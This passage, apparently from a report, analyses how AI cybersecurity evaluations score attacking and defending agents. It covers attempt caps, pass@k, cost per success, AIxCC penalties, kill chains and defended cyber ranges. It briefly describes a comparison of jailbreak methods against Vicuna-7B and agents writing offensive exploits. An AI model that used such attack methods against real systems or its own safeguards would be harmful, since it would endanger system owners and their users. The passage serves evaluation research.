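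Refusals also use up attempts without testing any skill. Codex CLI refused 14.1% of the time with o3-high and 11.2% with o4-mini, probably because it is instructed to be safe and the task required an exploit. If it refused more often in Exploit than in Patch, as that explanation implies, the attacker had fewer real attempts than the defender under the same nominal cap.

Using the same bugs for both roles has a statistical advantage, because it allows a comparison bug by bug. In the task-by-task results, Codex CLI with o3-high patched 14 bugs that it could not exploit and exploited only two that it could not patch. A split that lopsided is unlikely to be due to chance. The custom agent with Claude 3.7 exploited eight bugs that it could not patch and patched five that it could not exploit. That difference could easily be due to chance, so its success rates of 67.5% at exploiting and 60% at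 patching are only weak evidence that it is a better attacker than defender.

### The missing first-attempt scores

*BountyBench* reports only whether an agent succeeded within three attempts. Its appendices also combine the attempts on each task into one pass or fail, so readers cannot compare first-attempt scores with three-attempt scores.

The published three-attempt scores limit what the single-attempt rates can be. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is at most three times the average chance for a single attempt. A three-attempt score of 90% could therefore come from a single-attempt rate anywhere from 30% to 90%, and a score of 47.5% from a rate of about 16% to 47.5%, so the ranges overlap. If every bug were equally hard and the attempts were independent, Codex CLI with o3-high would have a single-attempt rate of about 54% for patching and 19% for exploiting, but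 real bugs differ in difficulty.

First-attempt scores matter because the number of attempts can change which role scores higher, even when both roles have the same cap. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of exploiting any bug on each attempt. As a defender, it always patches half of the bugs and never patches the others. With one attempt per role, it patches 50% and exploits 30%. With three, it still patches 50% but exploits about 66%. Equal caps remove one source of bias, but the evaluator still has to choose how many attempts to allow.

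The researchers released their run logs, so anyone could count how many successes came on the first attempt. Runs that ended early would not complicate the count, since every task had a first attempt.

### Knowing which attempt worked

pass@k gives credit if any one of k attempts works. That credit is only worth something in practice if someone can tell which attempt it was. An attacker usually can, because a working exploit produces a visible result, such as a shell or a file that should have been out of reach. A defender with three candidate patches has to decide which one to install, and there is no evaluator in the field to point to the good one.

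The difference can be large. If each patch independently has a 54% chance of being good, at least one of three will be good about 90% of the time. But a defender who can't tell them apart and installs one at random still gets a good patch only 54% of the time, so the two extra patches raise the score without making the system safer.

Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, makes a broader version of this complaint in the 2026 blog post *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*. Brooker calls pass@k "exponentially forgiving", since almost any agent looks good if k is large enough, and argues that users would regard a tool that worked once in ten tries as junk. Brooker accepts pass@k where tasks are simple, evaluators are reliable and no human is involved, because extra attempts then raise the success rate much faster than the cost.

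The post is about agents in general and doesn't mention security, but its exceptions fit attackers better than defenders. An attacker who runs a script against a server until the attack succeeds nearly meets all three conditions. A company changing the code of a product its customers depend on usually has people review the change, and its tests may miss the flaw, so the single-attempt rate is the better guide for that company.

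Even inside the trial, the two roles had unequal access to a success check. *BountyBench* lists the verifier among the materials for Exploit tasks but not for Patch tasks, and it encourages exploiting agents to test their scripts before they submit. The custom agent with Claude 3.7 tested first in 20 of its 27 successful exploit runs. In one task, it learned from a test that its account lacked a permission its plan required, and it changed the plan before submitting. The custom agent with Gemini 2.5 began with a similar script, submitted it without a test and failed. Exploiting agents could therefore make many more than three tries under a cap of three submissions.

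Still, defenders can sometimes check their own patches. A good bug report explains how to reproduce the flaw, and a defender can turn those steps into a test and run it on each patch. Most projects also have tests that show whether the software still works. The custom agent with Claude 3.7 stopped the known exploit on 34 of the 40 bugs, but ten of those patches broke something else, so it scored 60% instead of 85%. A defender who ran both kinds of test could reject many bad patches and get some real benefit from three attempts. But building the tests can take a lot of work. The researchers found that bug reports were often unclear or incomplete, and that adding a system or a task could take them tens of hours.

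### One known exploit per patch

A working exploit proves that a flaw can be exploited, but no single test can prove that a patch works, because a patch has to stop every exploit of the flaw, including those nobody has written yet. *BountyBench* checks each patch against one exploit. The researchers acknowledge that a patch may pass without fully removing the flaw, and expect that more exploits per bug would make the check more reliable.

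These errors only raise the defender's score. In Heldt and colleagues' trial, a different exploit sometimes succeeded after the original had stopped working, so such errors can occur, but their size in these results is unknown. If one in ten accepted patches could be bypassed, a Patch score of 90% would fall to 81%.

The Exploit check is stricter. An exploit must work on the current version and fail on the fixed one, so an agent can't pass with a script that satisfies the verifier for an unrelated reason.

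### Ten bugs in one system

Per-bug scores also don't show how bugs add up within a system. An attacker can often choose the easiest bug, while a defender has to fix them all. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical system that has several bugs like those in the trial. It uses the headline scores of Codex CLI with o3-high, 90% for patching and 47.5% for exploiting, and treats the bugs as independent. The last column assumes that the defender works first and that the attacker can only exploit the bugs left unpatched.

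| Bugs in the system | Defender fixes all | Attacker exploits at least one, with no patching | Attacker exploits at least one after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 73% | 86% | 14% |
| 5 | 59% | 96% | 22% |
| 10 | 35% | 99.8% | 39% |

With one bug, the defender's score is almost twice the attacker's. With ten bugs, the defender has a 35% chance of fixing them all, while an attacker who finds the system unpatched has a 99.8% chance of exploiting at least one. This reversal comes from the number of bugs, so equal attempts per bug did not prevent it.

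But the last column shows that the 35% figure understates how useful the defender is. Patching cuts the attacker's chance from 99.8% to about 39%, even though it usually leaves at least one bug open. The attacker can't exploit some of the bugs that the defender leaves open.

The published *BountyBench* results allow a small check on the illustration. Eight of the 25 projects have more than one bug in the benchmark. The following counts group the task-by-task results by project.

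| Agent | Bugs exploited | Bugs patched | Projects with at least one bug exploited | Projects with every bug patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, o3-high | 24 of 40 | 36 of 40 | 18 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| Claude Code | 23 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 17 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Custom agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 19 of 25 | 13 of 25 |

Counting by project helps the attacker in every row. For Codex CLI, the defender's lead shrinks from 30 percentage points to 16. For the custom agent, the attacker's lead grows from 7.5 points to 24. Among the eight projects with several bugs, the custom agent exploited at least one bug in each but patched every bug in only two.

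The effect is milder than in the ten-bug illustration because no project has more than five bugs in the benchmark. Failed patches can also fall in the same project, as two of Codex CLI's four did, which leaves more projects fully patched than if failures were independent. Bugs from one project may belong to different versions of its code, so these counts don't describe attacks on a single running system.

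### When equal limits reversed a ranking

Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of equalizing attempt counts after the fact. They compared two jailbreak methods, DeepInception and rewriting, on 50 harmful requests to Vicuna-7B, a small open model. A request counted as a success if a language model judged any of the answers it evaluated to be harmful.

Under the original settings, DeepInception got one response per request, while rewriting got up to 25, from five separate searches of up to five rounds each. Rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and DeepInception on 32%. When both methods were limited to five responses per request, DeepInception's success rate rose to 66% and rewriting's fell to 16%.

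The number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. To limit rewriting to five responses, Nguyen and colleagues cut it from five searches to one, which also removed four of its five starting points. They acknowledge that the experiment can't separate these two changes. They didn't repeat the runs, and they note that equal numbers of responses don't mean equal computation, because rewriting makes extra calls to revise and assess its prompts.

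The change for DeepInception is easier to interpret because its prompts stayed the same and each got five responses instead of one. This change accounts for 34 points of the 82-point swing. The other 48 come from rewriting, where the two changes are mixed. Running five searches of one round each would also have produced five responses, and would have helped show how much the lost starting points mattered.

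The result also depends on which responses the evaluator counts. In the original settings, rewriting generated up to 25 responses, but only the last one from each of five searches was a candidate for the final judgment. An evaluator who equalized the number of responses judged, rather than the number generated, could have left rewriting unchanged and raised DeepInception to five. The published rates for those settings are nearly equal, at 64% and 66%.

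The experiment shows that "the same number of attempts" is incomplete without a unit. The same problem arises when an exploiting agent can test its script repeatedly before submitting it and a patching agent has less to test against. Both methods in the experiment are attacks, however, so it isn't direct evidence about attackers and defenders.

### A question about capability

Equal attempt counts remain useful for comparing capabilities, for example when a developer wants to know whether a new model has improved more as an attacker or as a defender. If the cap and the tasks stay the same across models, a change in the scores has fewer possible causes. Such comparisons go out of date quickly. The coding agents of 2025 were better at patching than at exploiting, but in Heldt and colleagues' later trial GPT-5.5 exploited more vulnerabilities than it repaired. The two trials used different bugs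 and checks, so they don't measure a trend, but the 2025 result can no longer be assumed to hold for current models.

Risk is a separate question from capability, because attackers and defenders outside the laboratory don't get equal numbers of attempts. The model in the earlier example has a 20% chance of exploiting a flaw on each attempt and a 50% chance of patching it. If the defender installs one patch, and a good patch shuts the attacker out, the attacker gets in 10% of the time with one attempt and about 45% of the time with ten, even though the model's capabilities haven't changed.

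The calculation requires the single-attempt rate for each role. An evaluator who runs an equal-count trial can supply those rates by publishing the result of every attempt. Readers can then apply whatever attempt caps fit their situation, which they couldn't do with only a score for success within three attempts.

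## The case for limiting attempts by cost

A cap of ten attempts is hard to interpret without knowing what each attempt costs. Ten attempts cost $1 in total at ten cents each, but $10,000 at $1,000 each, which not everyone can afford. A cap on attempts also doesn't hold spending equal, as the uneven token bills in *BountyBench* showed. Some evaluators therefore want to set the cap in money, by asking what a given attacker or defender can afford and allowing as many attempts as that budget buys.

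A cap on attempts can also make the less dangerous attacker look more dangerous. Suppose a large model breaks into a server in 10% of attempts at $10 each, and a small model does so in 2% of attempts at $1 each. With one attempt each, the large model is five times as likely to succeed. If each has $100 to spend and attempts are independent, the large model gets ten attempts and a 65% chance of success, while the small one gets 100 attempts and an 87% chance.

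### Expected cost per success

The usual measure on this view is expected cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes that evaluators report it alongside the success rate. Irregular sells evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in how developers test their models, but the arithmetic is easy to check. Irregular gives two examples from its own challenges, using an unnamed model that was among the best available around the end of 2025. Each attempt is a single run that ends when the agent solves the challenge or reaches a step limit.

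| Challenge | Success rate | Cost per run | Cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Network attack | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The last column is the expected cost of one success, calculated as the cost per run divided by the success rate. Even at a success rate of 1.7%, that cost is $224, which many attackers could pay. Irregular concludes that evaluators should treat such a challenge as practically solved.

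An attacker with $224, enough for the average number of runs needed, may still fail. At a success rate of 1.7%, that average is about 59 runs, and if runs are independent, 59 runs produce at least one success only 64% of the time. A 90% chance takes about 135 runs, or $514. This is more than twice the average because the average includes attackers who succeed early, whereas a budget for a 90% chance has to cover all but the unluckiest tenth. Half of all attackers succeed within 41 runs, for about $156.

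The same calculation turns an attacker's budget into an attempt cap for each challenge:

| Budget | Cryptography: runs | Chance of success | Network attack: runs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 26 | 36% | 2 | 8% |
| $500 | 131 | 89% | 12 | 40% |
| $1,000 | 262 | 99% | 24 | 64% |

The network attack has the higher success rate per run, but at every budget in the table it is less likely to succeed than the other attack.

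The $965 figure depends partly on when the evaluator stops a failing run. The network challenge allowed 1,000 steps, while the cryptography challenge allowed 100. Successful runs cost $7.15 on average, which implies that failed runs cost about $41.60. If every successful run cost less than $10, which the published averages can't confirm, an attacker who stopped each run at $10 would reduce the expected cost per success to about $238. Irregular also criticizes fixed step limits because they make results depend on an arbitrary boundary as well as on the model's ability.

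The estimate is also imprecise when successes are rare. Irregular doesn't say how many runs it made, but one success in 24 would give a rate of about 4.16%. If that was the count, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost per success could be from $190 to $38,000.

Spending also affects how to interpret failure. Irregular contrasts a task that is still unsolved after $10,000 in tokens (the units of text by which developers charge for a model) with one that the evaluator abandoned after $2. It regards zero successes as a likely sign that the model lacks the capability, but this inference is safe only after a lot of spending. A hundred failed runs at $3.81 each would cost $381 and, at 95% confidence, would still be consistent with a true success rate of almost 3%, at which each success would cost about $129 on average.

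### Attacks that cost less than $10

Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* applied the measure to ten websites modeled on real security failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all 2025 models, solved the same nine. The expected cost per success was under $1 for six of these and between $1 and $10 for the other three.

On those three, agents succeeded in 30% to 60% of runs, at about $2 a run. At those rates, five independent runs would cost about $10 and have an 83% to 99% chance of at least one success.

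Most of the websites were based on kinds of flaws for which companies had paid bounties of $2,000 to $27,500. The comparison favors the agents, because each one was sent to a website known to have a flaw. When the researchers instead gave agents the whole domain that hosted the challenges, the agents found fewer flags and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. Wiz Research and Irregular also leave out the cost of building an agent, adapting it to a target and paying a person to supervise it.

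Spending more on attempts doesn't always help. In a real investigation, an agent made about 500 tool calls over an hour and failed to find how an intruder had entered, because it kept to the starting points it had been given. A human investigator who searched more widely found the answer in about five minutes. Repeating the agent's search would have increased the cost without making success much more likely.

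### Attack and defense on the same budget

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) used cost to compare attacking and defending agents. They tested 16 models between May and July 2026: five from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and nine from other developers, including DeepSeek v4 Flash and Kimi K3. Attacking and defending agents used the same software around the models, except for the tools.

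The offensive task was Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges in which agents could run commands and Python programs. The defensive task was BOTS v1 ("Boss of the SOC", or security operations center), which has 31 scored questions about two recorded intrusions. Agents answered them by searching logs and could also pay for outside lookups. An attempt was one run on one challenge or question. Each model normally made three attempts at each challenge or question, for a total of 117 runs on Cybench and 93 on BOTS v1. A Cybench run could submit up to three answers. The usual spending cap was $2.10 per run.

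Kassianik and colleagues replayed the records to see how a smaller budget would have changed the results, counting any run that cost more than $0.80 as a failure. The table gives the share of Cybench runs that succeeded and the share of BOTS v1 points earned.

| Model | Cybench within $0.80 | Cybench, full budget | BOTS v1 within $0.80 | BOTS v1, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |
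| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |

The extra budget raised the offensive score by about 11 percentage points on average and the defensive score by about 3. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that attack and defense scale differently. With only three models, the evidence is suggestive at best, and GPT-5.5 gained more on defense than on offense. (They also replayed DeepSeek v4 Pro, but its Cybench runs had a cap of $0.75, so a comparison at $0.80 can't show any gain.)

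The models also had unequal room to improve. Opus 4.8 already had 91.3% of the defensive points at $0.80, so it could gain at most 8.7 percentage points. It closed 30% of that gap, and 42% of the corresponding gap on offense. GPT-5.5 closed about 30% of the gap on each side. Only DeepSeek v4 Flash differed widely between the two sides, closing 43% of the gap on offense and none on defense.

Kassianik and colleagues also ran DeepSeek v4 Flash on the defensive task with the cap doubled to $4.20 per run. Its score rose from 73.0% to 73.9%, a difference well within chance. But the agent spent less in total under the higher cap, $39.29 against $43.50, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of more spending. Some runs stopped at a separate limit of 250 messages, 14 of the 93 under the higher cap and 8 under the lower one.

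Capping tool calls gives similar results. On BOTS v1, the defensive task, the strongest models came close to their best accuracy within about 20 calls. DeepSeek v4 Flash needed more than 100 to level off, and did so at a lower accuracy. On Cybench, the offensive task, most models leveled off within about 50 calls, but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving challenges after 800. Extra calls helped that model on offense but did little on defense. Kassianik and colleagues suggest that extra calls on the defensive task often come after the agent has missed the key evidence.

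Memorization may also help explain the flat defensive curve. BOTS v1 has been public since 2017, and models may have seen its answers in training. With no tools and only the question text, GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the points and Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%. A model needs almost none of its budget to recall an answer, so a larger budget can't improve that answer. The task also tests a narrow kind of defense, because agents investigated an old intrusion and didn't patch a system or block an attack.

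### When the cheapest attacker mostly refuses

*Beyond Success Rate* reports a cost of $1.16 per solved challenge for GPT-5.5 on Cybench, but that figure divides the spending on all three runs per challenge by the number of challenges solved in an average round. Dividing the $42.47 total by the roughly 110 successful runs gives an expected cost per success of about $0.39. The other models' figures shrink by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change.

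In that ranking, the cheapest attacker is GPT-5.6 Sol, at about $0.14 per success. It refused in 106 of its 117 runs and solved the challenge in the other 11. Refusals add almost nothing to the total cost, and the 11 successes may have come from challenges that were easy or looked harmless. An attacker who needed a different challenge solved could pay for many more refusals without getting a solution. When Kassianik and colleagues repeated the test after OpenAI had verified their account, Sol succeeded in 87.2% of runs. The cost per success should therefore be reported with the success rate, preferably for each task.

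The average cost per success also doesn't show how much the next success will cost. Raising DeepSeek v4 Flash's cap from $0.80 to $2.10 added about $18 to the total cost and produced about 12 more successful runs. The extra successes cost roughly $1.50 each, compared with $0.34 for those within the lower cap. The higher figure is the relevant one for an attacker deciding whether to keep going.

### Charging defenders for wrong answers

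Under a spending cap, every attempt costs something, but a bad patch costs as much in tokens as a good one. Some scoring rules also penalize wrong answers. In BOTS v1, each wrong answer reveals a hint, if one is available, and the hint's point value is deducted from the points for a later correct answer. The penalty was small in practice. Opus 4.8 lost about 133 of 10,300 points to hints, compared with 500 to questions it never got right.

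The final of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA, penalized errors and limited spending. In August 2025, seven teams entered autonomous systems that searched open-source software for flaws and wrote patches for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. Under AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), anything a system submitted after exhausting either budget earned no points.

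The attempt in this contest is a submission. A proof that a flaw exists was worth up to 2 points and a patch up to 6, and both values fell by as much as half as the deadline approached. For each challenge, the organizers multiplied the team's points by

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the number of accurate submissions divided by the number of accurate and inaccurate ones together. A patch that failed to build or didn't fix any known flaw counted as inaccurate, and so did an earlier patch that a newer one had replaced. A patch that fixed the flaw but failed the software's ordinary tests earned nothing and left r unchanged. AIxCC reasoned that developers normally revise patches after such failures.

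Suppose a team submits two correct proofs and two correct patches at once, for 16 points from four accurate submissions. The table shows its score after various numbers of inaccurate patches, excluding the extra points available for linking findings.

| Inaccurate patches | r | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 16.0 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.9984 | 15.97 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.9375 | 15.0 |
| 6 | 40% | 0.8704 | 13.9 |
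| 12 | 25% | 0.6836 | 10.9 |
| 36 | 10% | 0.3439 | 5.5 |

The rule allows some guessing but discourages a lot of it, because the first mistake barely lowers the team's score and later ones lower it more. With no mistakes so far, the team would gain on average by submitting another full-value patch even if the patch had only a 0.5% chance of being right. After six mistakes, the patch would need about an 8% chance.

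Penalties for inaccurate submissions changed the final ranking. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, report that the security company Theori lost 16.3 points to them, the most of any team. Theori finished third with 210.7 points, behind Trail of Bits with 219.4, but without the penalties it would have led by about 227 to 220. Five of the seven teams lost about one point or less.

The penalty for errors also influenced what teams submitted. Team Atlanta, which won, could generate patches without first proving that a flaw existed, but decided not to after long debate. About 91% of its submissions were accurate, against 44% of Theori's. Theori did submit patches without such proof, and three were correct. A penalty for errors can therefore deter teams from submitting some good patches along with the bad ones, and an evaluator has to decide how many good patches are worth losing.

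The spending limit had less effect. Five teams used under a quarter of their language-model budget, and the winner used 59%. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the difference in scores to reliability, because several systems crashed or stopped working partway through.

### Costs missing from the token bill

DARPA put the average cost of a competition task at about $152 and compared it with bug bounties, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a company that receives a patch still has to check it, install it and deal with anything it breaks.

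Checking a patch can cost far more than writing it. Zhang and colleagues had two simple patching agents, both running on the 2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, try to fix the 63 flaws that the organizers had planted. The model bill was about $341. One agent produced patches that passed the automatic checks for 53 flaws and the other for 57, but human reviewers found that 38% and 46% of these patches, respectively, were wrong. That left 64 correct fixes, at about $5 each in model costs. The review took two person-weeks. At an assumed $100 an hour, the review would add about $125 per correct fix, more than 20 times the model cost.

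Deployment adds delay as well as expense. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, the contest's systems patched a flaw in 45 minutes on average. An official at ARPA-H, the US health research agency that co-organized the contest, said health care organizations take an average of 491 days, compared with 60 to 90 in other sectors. If most of that time goes to testing and installing patches, writing them faster barely shortens the period in which attackers can keep trying.

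Kassianik and colleagues also leave out the cost of false alarms. They count tokens and paid lookups but not analysts' time, so a defending agent that sends its team after a harmless event looks as cheap as one that stays quiet. An attacker's failed run usually wastes only the attacker's money, but a defender's mistake can take up hours of a colleague's time or take a service offline. A fair budget for the defender would include this lost time and disruption, even if the evaluator has to estimate them.

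The attacker's costs are uncertain for other reasons, including falling prices. Irregular gives the hypothetical example of an attack that costs $500 now and $50 a year later. At a tenth of the price, the $514 budget from the cryptography example would buy about 1,350 runs instead of 135. An attempt cap based on last year's prices would then be far too low, which is why Irregular recommends repeating tests regularly or publishing token counts that readers can convert to current prices. Falling token prices don't reduce the cost of human review, so they may help attackers more than defenders.

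Attackers also pay different amounts for the same result. A skilled group that has already built its own tools may spend less per run than the evaluator did, while a beginner who can't reproduce the evaluator's setup may spend more. Irregular suggests leaving a margin for this in the risk estimate, but doesn't say how large it should be.

Irregular limits its proposal to attackers with modest means who can try many targets and lose little when they fail. A state-backed group trying to enter one closely watched system could afford thousands of runs, but the price of a run hardly matters if a single detected failure would end the operation.

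## The case that failed attempts cost the attacker

When an agent fails in a test, the evaluator usually resets the server and starts the next run, so the attacker loses only the price of the run. An intruder who fails inside a real network may set off an alarm, lose control of machines already compromised and leave behind tools that the defender can study. On this view, a high pass@k exaggerates the danger, because few attackers could make k attempts before defenders shut them out. The claim that an attacker needs only one success can also be reversed, because an intrusion has several stages and the attacker must get every stage right, while the defender may need to catch only one mistake.

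### Getting through every stage

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), of the defense contractor Lockheed Martin, made this argument in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns*. They divided an intrusion into seven stages, which they called a kill chain. The attacker researches the target, prepares a harmful file, delivers it, gets it to run, installs a lasting way in, opens a channel for remote control and then goes after the data. In their view, attackers have "no inherent advantage over defenders" because blocking any one stage stops the intrusion.

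Suppose an intrusion has five stages, and the attacker has an independent 80% chance of passing each. The chance of passing all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. A defender who stops the attacker only one time in five at each stage therefore stops two campaigns in three, where a campaign is one attempt at the whole intrusion.

Having to complete several stages lowers the attacker's chance of success, and retries restore part of it. If failure carries no penalty, three independent campaigns give the attacker a 70% chance of at least one success, and ten give 98%.

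Stages may also be less independent than this calculation assumes. In one exercise in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, one shared administrator password let the attacker into six machines it had been unable to enter. If one weakness gets an attacker through all five stages, the chance of success per campaign could be as high as 80%.

Hutchins and colleagues argue that retrying hurts the attacker. Intruders reuse tools and servers to keep their costs down, so a defender who studies one failed campaign can recognize the next. In their example, an attacker makes three attempts over seven months. In December, the defenders block the delivery and discover an exploit they had no protection against. In March, the attacker reuses the exploit with a new delivery method that gets past the December defenses, but another protection stops the attack. By June, the defenders have protections at every stage of the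 attack, from preparing the malicious file to remote control.

Suppose each failed campaign halved the attacker's chance in the next. If the first campaign had a 33% chance, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in three campaigns would be 48% instead of 70%, and even unlimited campaigns would give only slightly better than even odds. The halving is illustrative and doesn't measure how much defenders learn.

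### How long a campaign takes

Lohn describes two purposes for several layers of defense. One is to put up enough barriers that no single campaign gets through them all. The other is to slow the attacker long enough for the defender to detect and remove the intrusion. Defenders can add delays, for example by locking an account after several wrong passwords or by requiring a person to approve large file transfers.

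Time also limits the number of attempts. If a campaign takes 30 days, an attacker with a 90-day deadline can make three attempts, which gives the 70% chance of success above. Lohn points out that AI could shorten campaigns, but that one slow stage keeps the whole campaign slow. Suppose each of the five stages takes six days, and AI makes four of them ten times faster. The campaign then takes 8.4 days, which is less than four times as fast. But the attacker can now complete ten campaigns before the deadline, and the chance of at least one success rises to 98%.

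More campaigns also give the defender more chances to detect the attacker. Lohn writes that a discovered attempt can help defenders trace an attack to its source and disrupt the attacker's equipment, which may stop later attacks as well as the current one. Attackers sometimes delay a stage because using a secret method gives the defender a chance to observe it and adapt.

### The intruder's dilemma

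In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, Bejtlich (2009) contrasted the claim that an attacker needs to succeed only once with its reverse, which he called the intruder's dilemma. The defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder to start a response.

More attempts raise the defender's chance of detecting the attacker, by the same arithmetic that raises the attacker's chance of success. If the defender has an independent 5% chance of noticing each action, the chance of noticing at least one of 32 actions is 81%. Bejtlich likewise argues that discovery becomes more likely as an intrusion spreads to more machines.

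This depends on what the defender can see. Bejtlich notes that security teams often don't control the computers they protect, so they may be unable to install the monitoring they need. *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), posted on the same TaoSecurity blog a month later, adds that intruders are harder to detect when they stay only briefly or take little data. Short stays and small thefts also limit the damage, but that may not matter to an attacker who wants one small file or password.

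Detecting an attack hinders the attacker only if the defender acts on the alert. The defender still has to find every machine the attacker controls, remove the attacker's access and close the route they used to get in.

### What costly failure does to the odds

The effect depends on how often a failed attempt ends the attacker's series of attempts. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and q the chance that a failed attempt ends the series because the defender permanently shuts the attacker out. The following formula is an original derivation, not a published result.

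Let S be the chance that the attacker eventually succeeds. The next attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − q), it fails without ending the series, and the attacker is back at the start with the same chance S. Therefore

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)S

and solving for S gives

S = p / (p + q(1 − p))

The numerator is the chance that an attempt decides the outcome in the attacker's favor, and the denominator is the chance that it decides the outcome either way. The table gives the results for a 5% chance per attempt and for the five-stage campaign.

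| Chance that a failure ends the series (q) | Eventual success, p = 5% | Average number of attempts, p = 5% | Eventual success, p = 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 84% | 17 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 7 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 2 | 49% |
| 1 | 5% | 1 | 33% |

If q is 0, the attacker can keep trying until something works, as unlimited-attempt scoring assumes. If q is 1, the attacker gets one attempt, as in a single-attempt test. The two scoring rules are therefore the ends of one scale, and a real attacker's position between them depends on q.

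Even a small q greatly reduces a weak attacker's chance of success. With a 5% chance per attempt and a limit of 100 attempts, the attacker succeeds 99.4% of the time if failures never end the series, but only 34% of the time if one failure in ten does. Eight attempts with no risk of being stopped would give about the same 34%. The stronger attacker in the last column still succeeds 83% of the time at the same q, so the threat of detection works best when other defenses already keep p low.

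The formula assumes that p and q are constant. In practice, each failure may lead the defender to strengthen the network and may teach the attacker something. After some failures, the attacker only loses a few days or has to replace a server, which slows the series of attempts without ending it. The value of p must also account for alarms that stop an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded.

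### Attacks on a defended range

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, published in April 2026, put defending agents into the range while the attack was under way. It used three platforms. The attackers were tested alone in two Hack The Box labs. MHBench, an open-source platform, had eight scenarios of 2 to 30 machines with a one-hour limit. The company CYBER RANGES supplied a corporate exercise with about 20 machines and a military one with about 15, both without a fixed time limit.

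An attempt in this trial is one session, in which the agent can try many approaches. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, was the attacker in every defended session. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model meant to run on an organization's own computers.

Without a defender, the attackers' success ranged from 41% (67 of 164 flags across all the MHBench scenarios) to 100%. The researchers report that defenders reduced the range to 0–55%, but the 55% has a different denominator. In the corporate exercise, the attacker took control of 11 of 13 machines without a defender and 6 with one. Six is 55% of the 11 machines taken without a defender, but 46% of all 13.

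The 0–55% range also leaves out weaker defenses. When a defender guarded only one machine, the attacker still captured 4 of 6 flags on a small MHBench network. On a large one, it captured 18 to 21 of 30, compared with 20 when there was no defender. When defending agents covered every machine, the attacker captured no flags on either network, whichever model was defending. But on the large network, the defenders' firewall rules made every server unreachable. The score counted only flags, so defenders lost no points for cutting off legitimate users. The zero-flag result also shows the effect of keeping an attacker out, which is different from how much detection sets back an attacker who can get in.

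The four defended sessions on CYBER RANGES say more about detection.

| Exercise | Defender | First detection | Containment | Machines lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate | Opus 4.6 | about 2 hours | never | 6 of 13 |
| Corporate | alias2-mini | about 20 minutes | never | 11 of 13 |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 32 minutes | 48 minutes | 0 of 15 |
| Military | alias2-mini | never | never | 0 of 15 |

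The defender detected the attacker in three sessions but contained it in only one. In the corporate exercise, the Opus 4.6 defender blocked the attacker's address and changed passwords across the network, but left its own monitoring system poorly secured. The attacker used that system to take over the network after about 12 hours, compared with about 4 without a defender, so detection delayed the attacker but did not stop it. The alias2-mini defender detected the attack much sooner, but then locked itself out of its own machine.

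In one session of the military exercise, the attacker failed even though alias2-mini didn't notice it, because the network's built-in protections held. Only the other military session is a clear case of detection ending an attack.

Attackers could keep trying after a defender had blocked them. In the contained session, the attacker spent the remaining six hours looking for a way around the block and failed. But it had never controlled any of the machines, so the session doesn't show whether an intruder could return after losing a foothold. The attacker also worked from a single machine, whereas a real attacker might start again from a different network.

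The comparison with undefended sessions is weaker evidence than the headline result implies. The undefended attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over the military network, while one defended session lasted under seven hours and the other under five. The attacker took only three machines in the first undefended session, which lasted just over four hours. In the corporate exercise, an undefended session also ended with 6 of 13 machines lost, although crashed workstations had held that attacker back. Each defended setup on CYBER RANGES ran only once, so chance could explain much of the difference.

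The trial also favored the defenders by giving them a map of the network, administrator passwords and a 30-minute head start on the CYBER RANGES platform. The researchers told the attacker to work quietly, but it set off thousands of alerts. A stealthier attacker would face a lower q, and the researchers acknowledge that the trial probably overstates how well defenders detect intrusions.

The researchers also have a commercial interest in the result. Most of them work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software, and three work for CYBER RANGES. The paper declares no competing interests. It promotes alias2-mini as having detected the corporate attack ten times faster than Opus 4.6, but the reported times, about 20 minutes and about 2 hours, show that alias2-mini was about six times faster.

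### The UK government's ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has run longer attacks with no one defending. Its range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how the range groups these steps into nine milestones, ending with the theft of data from a protected database.

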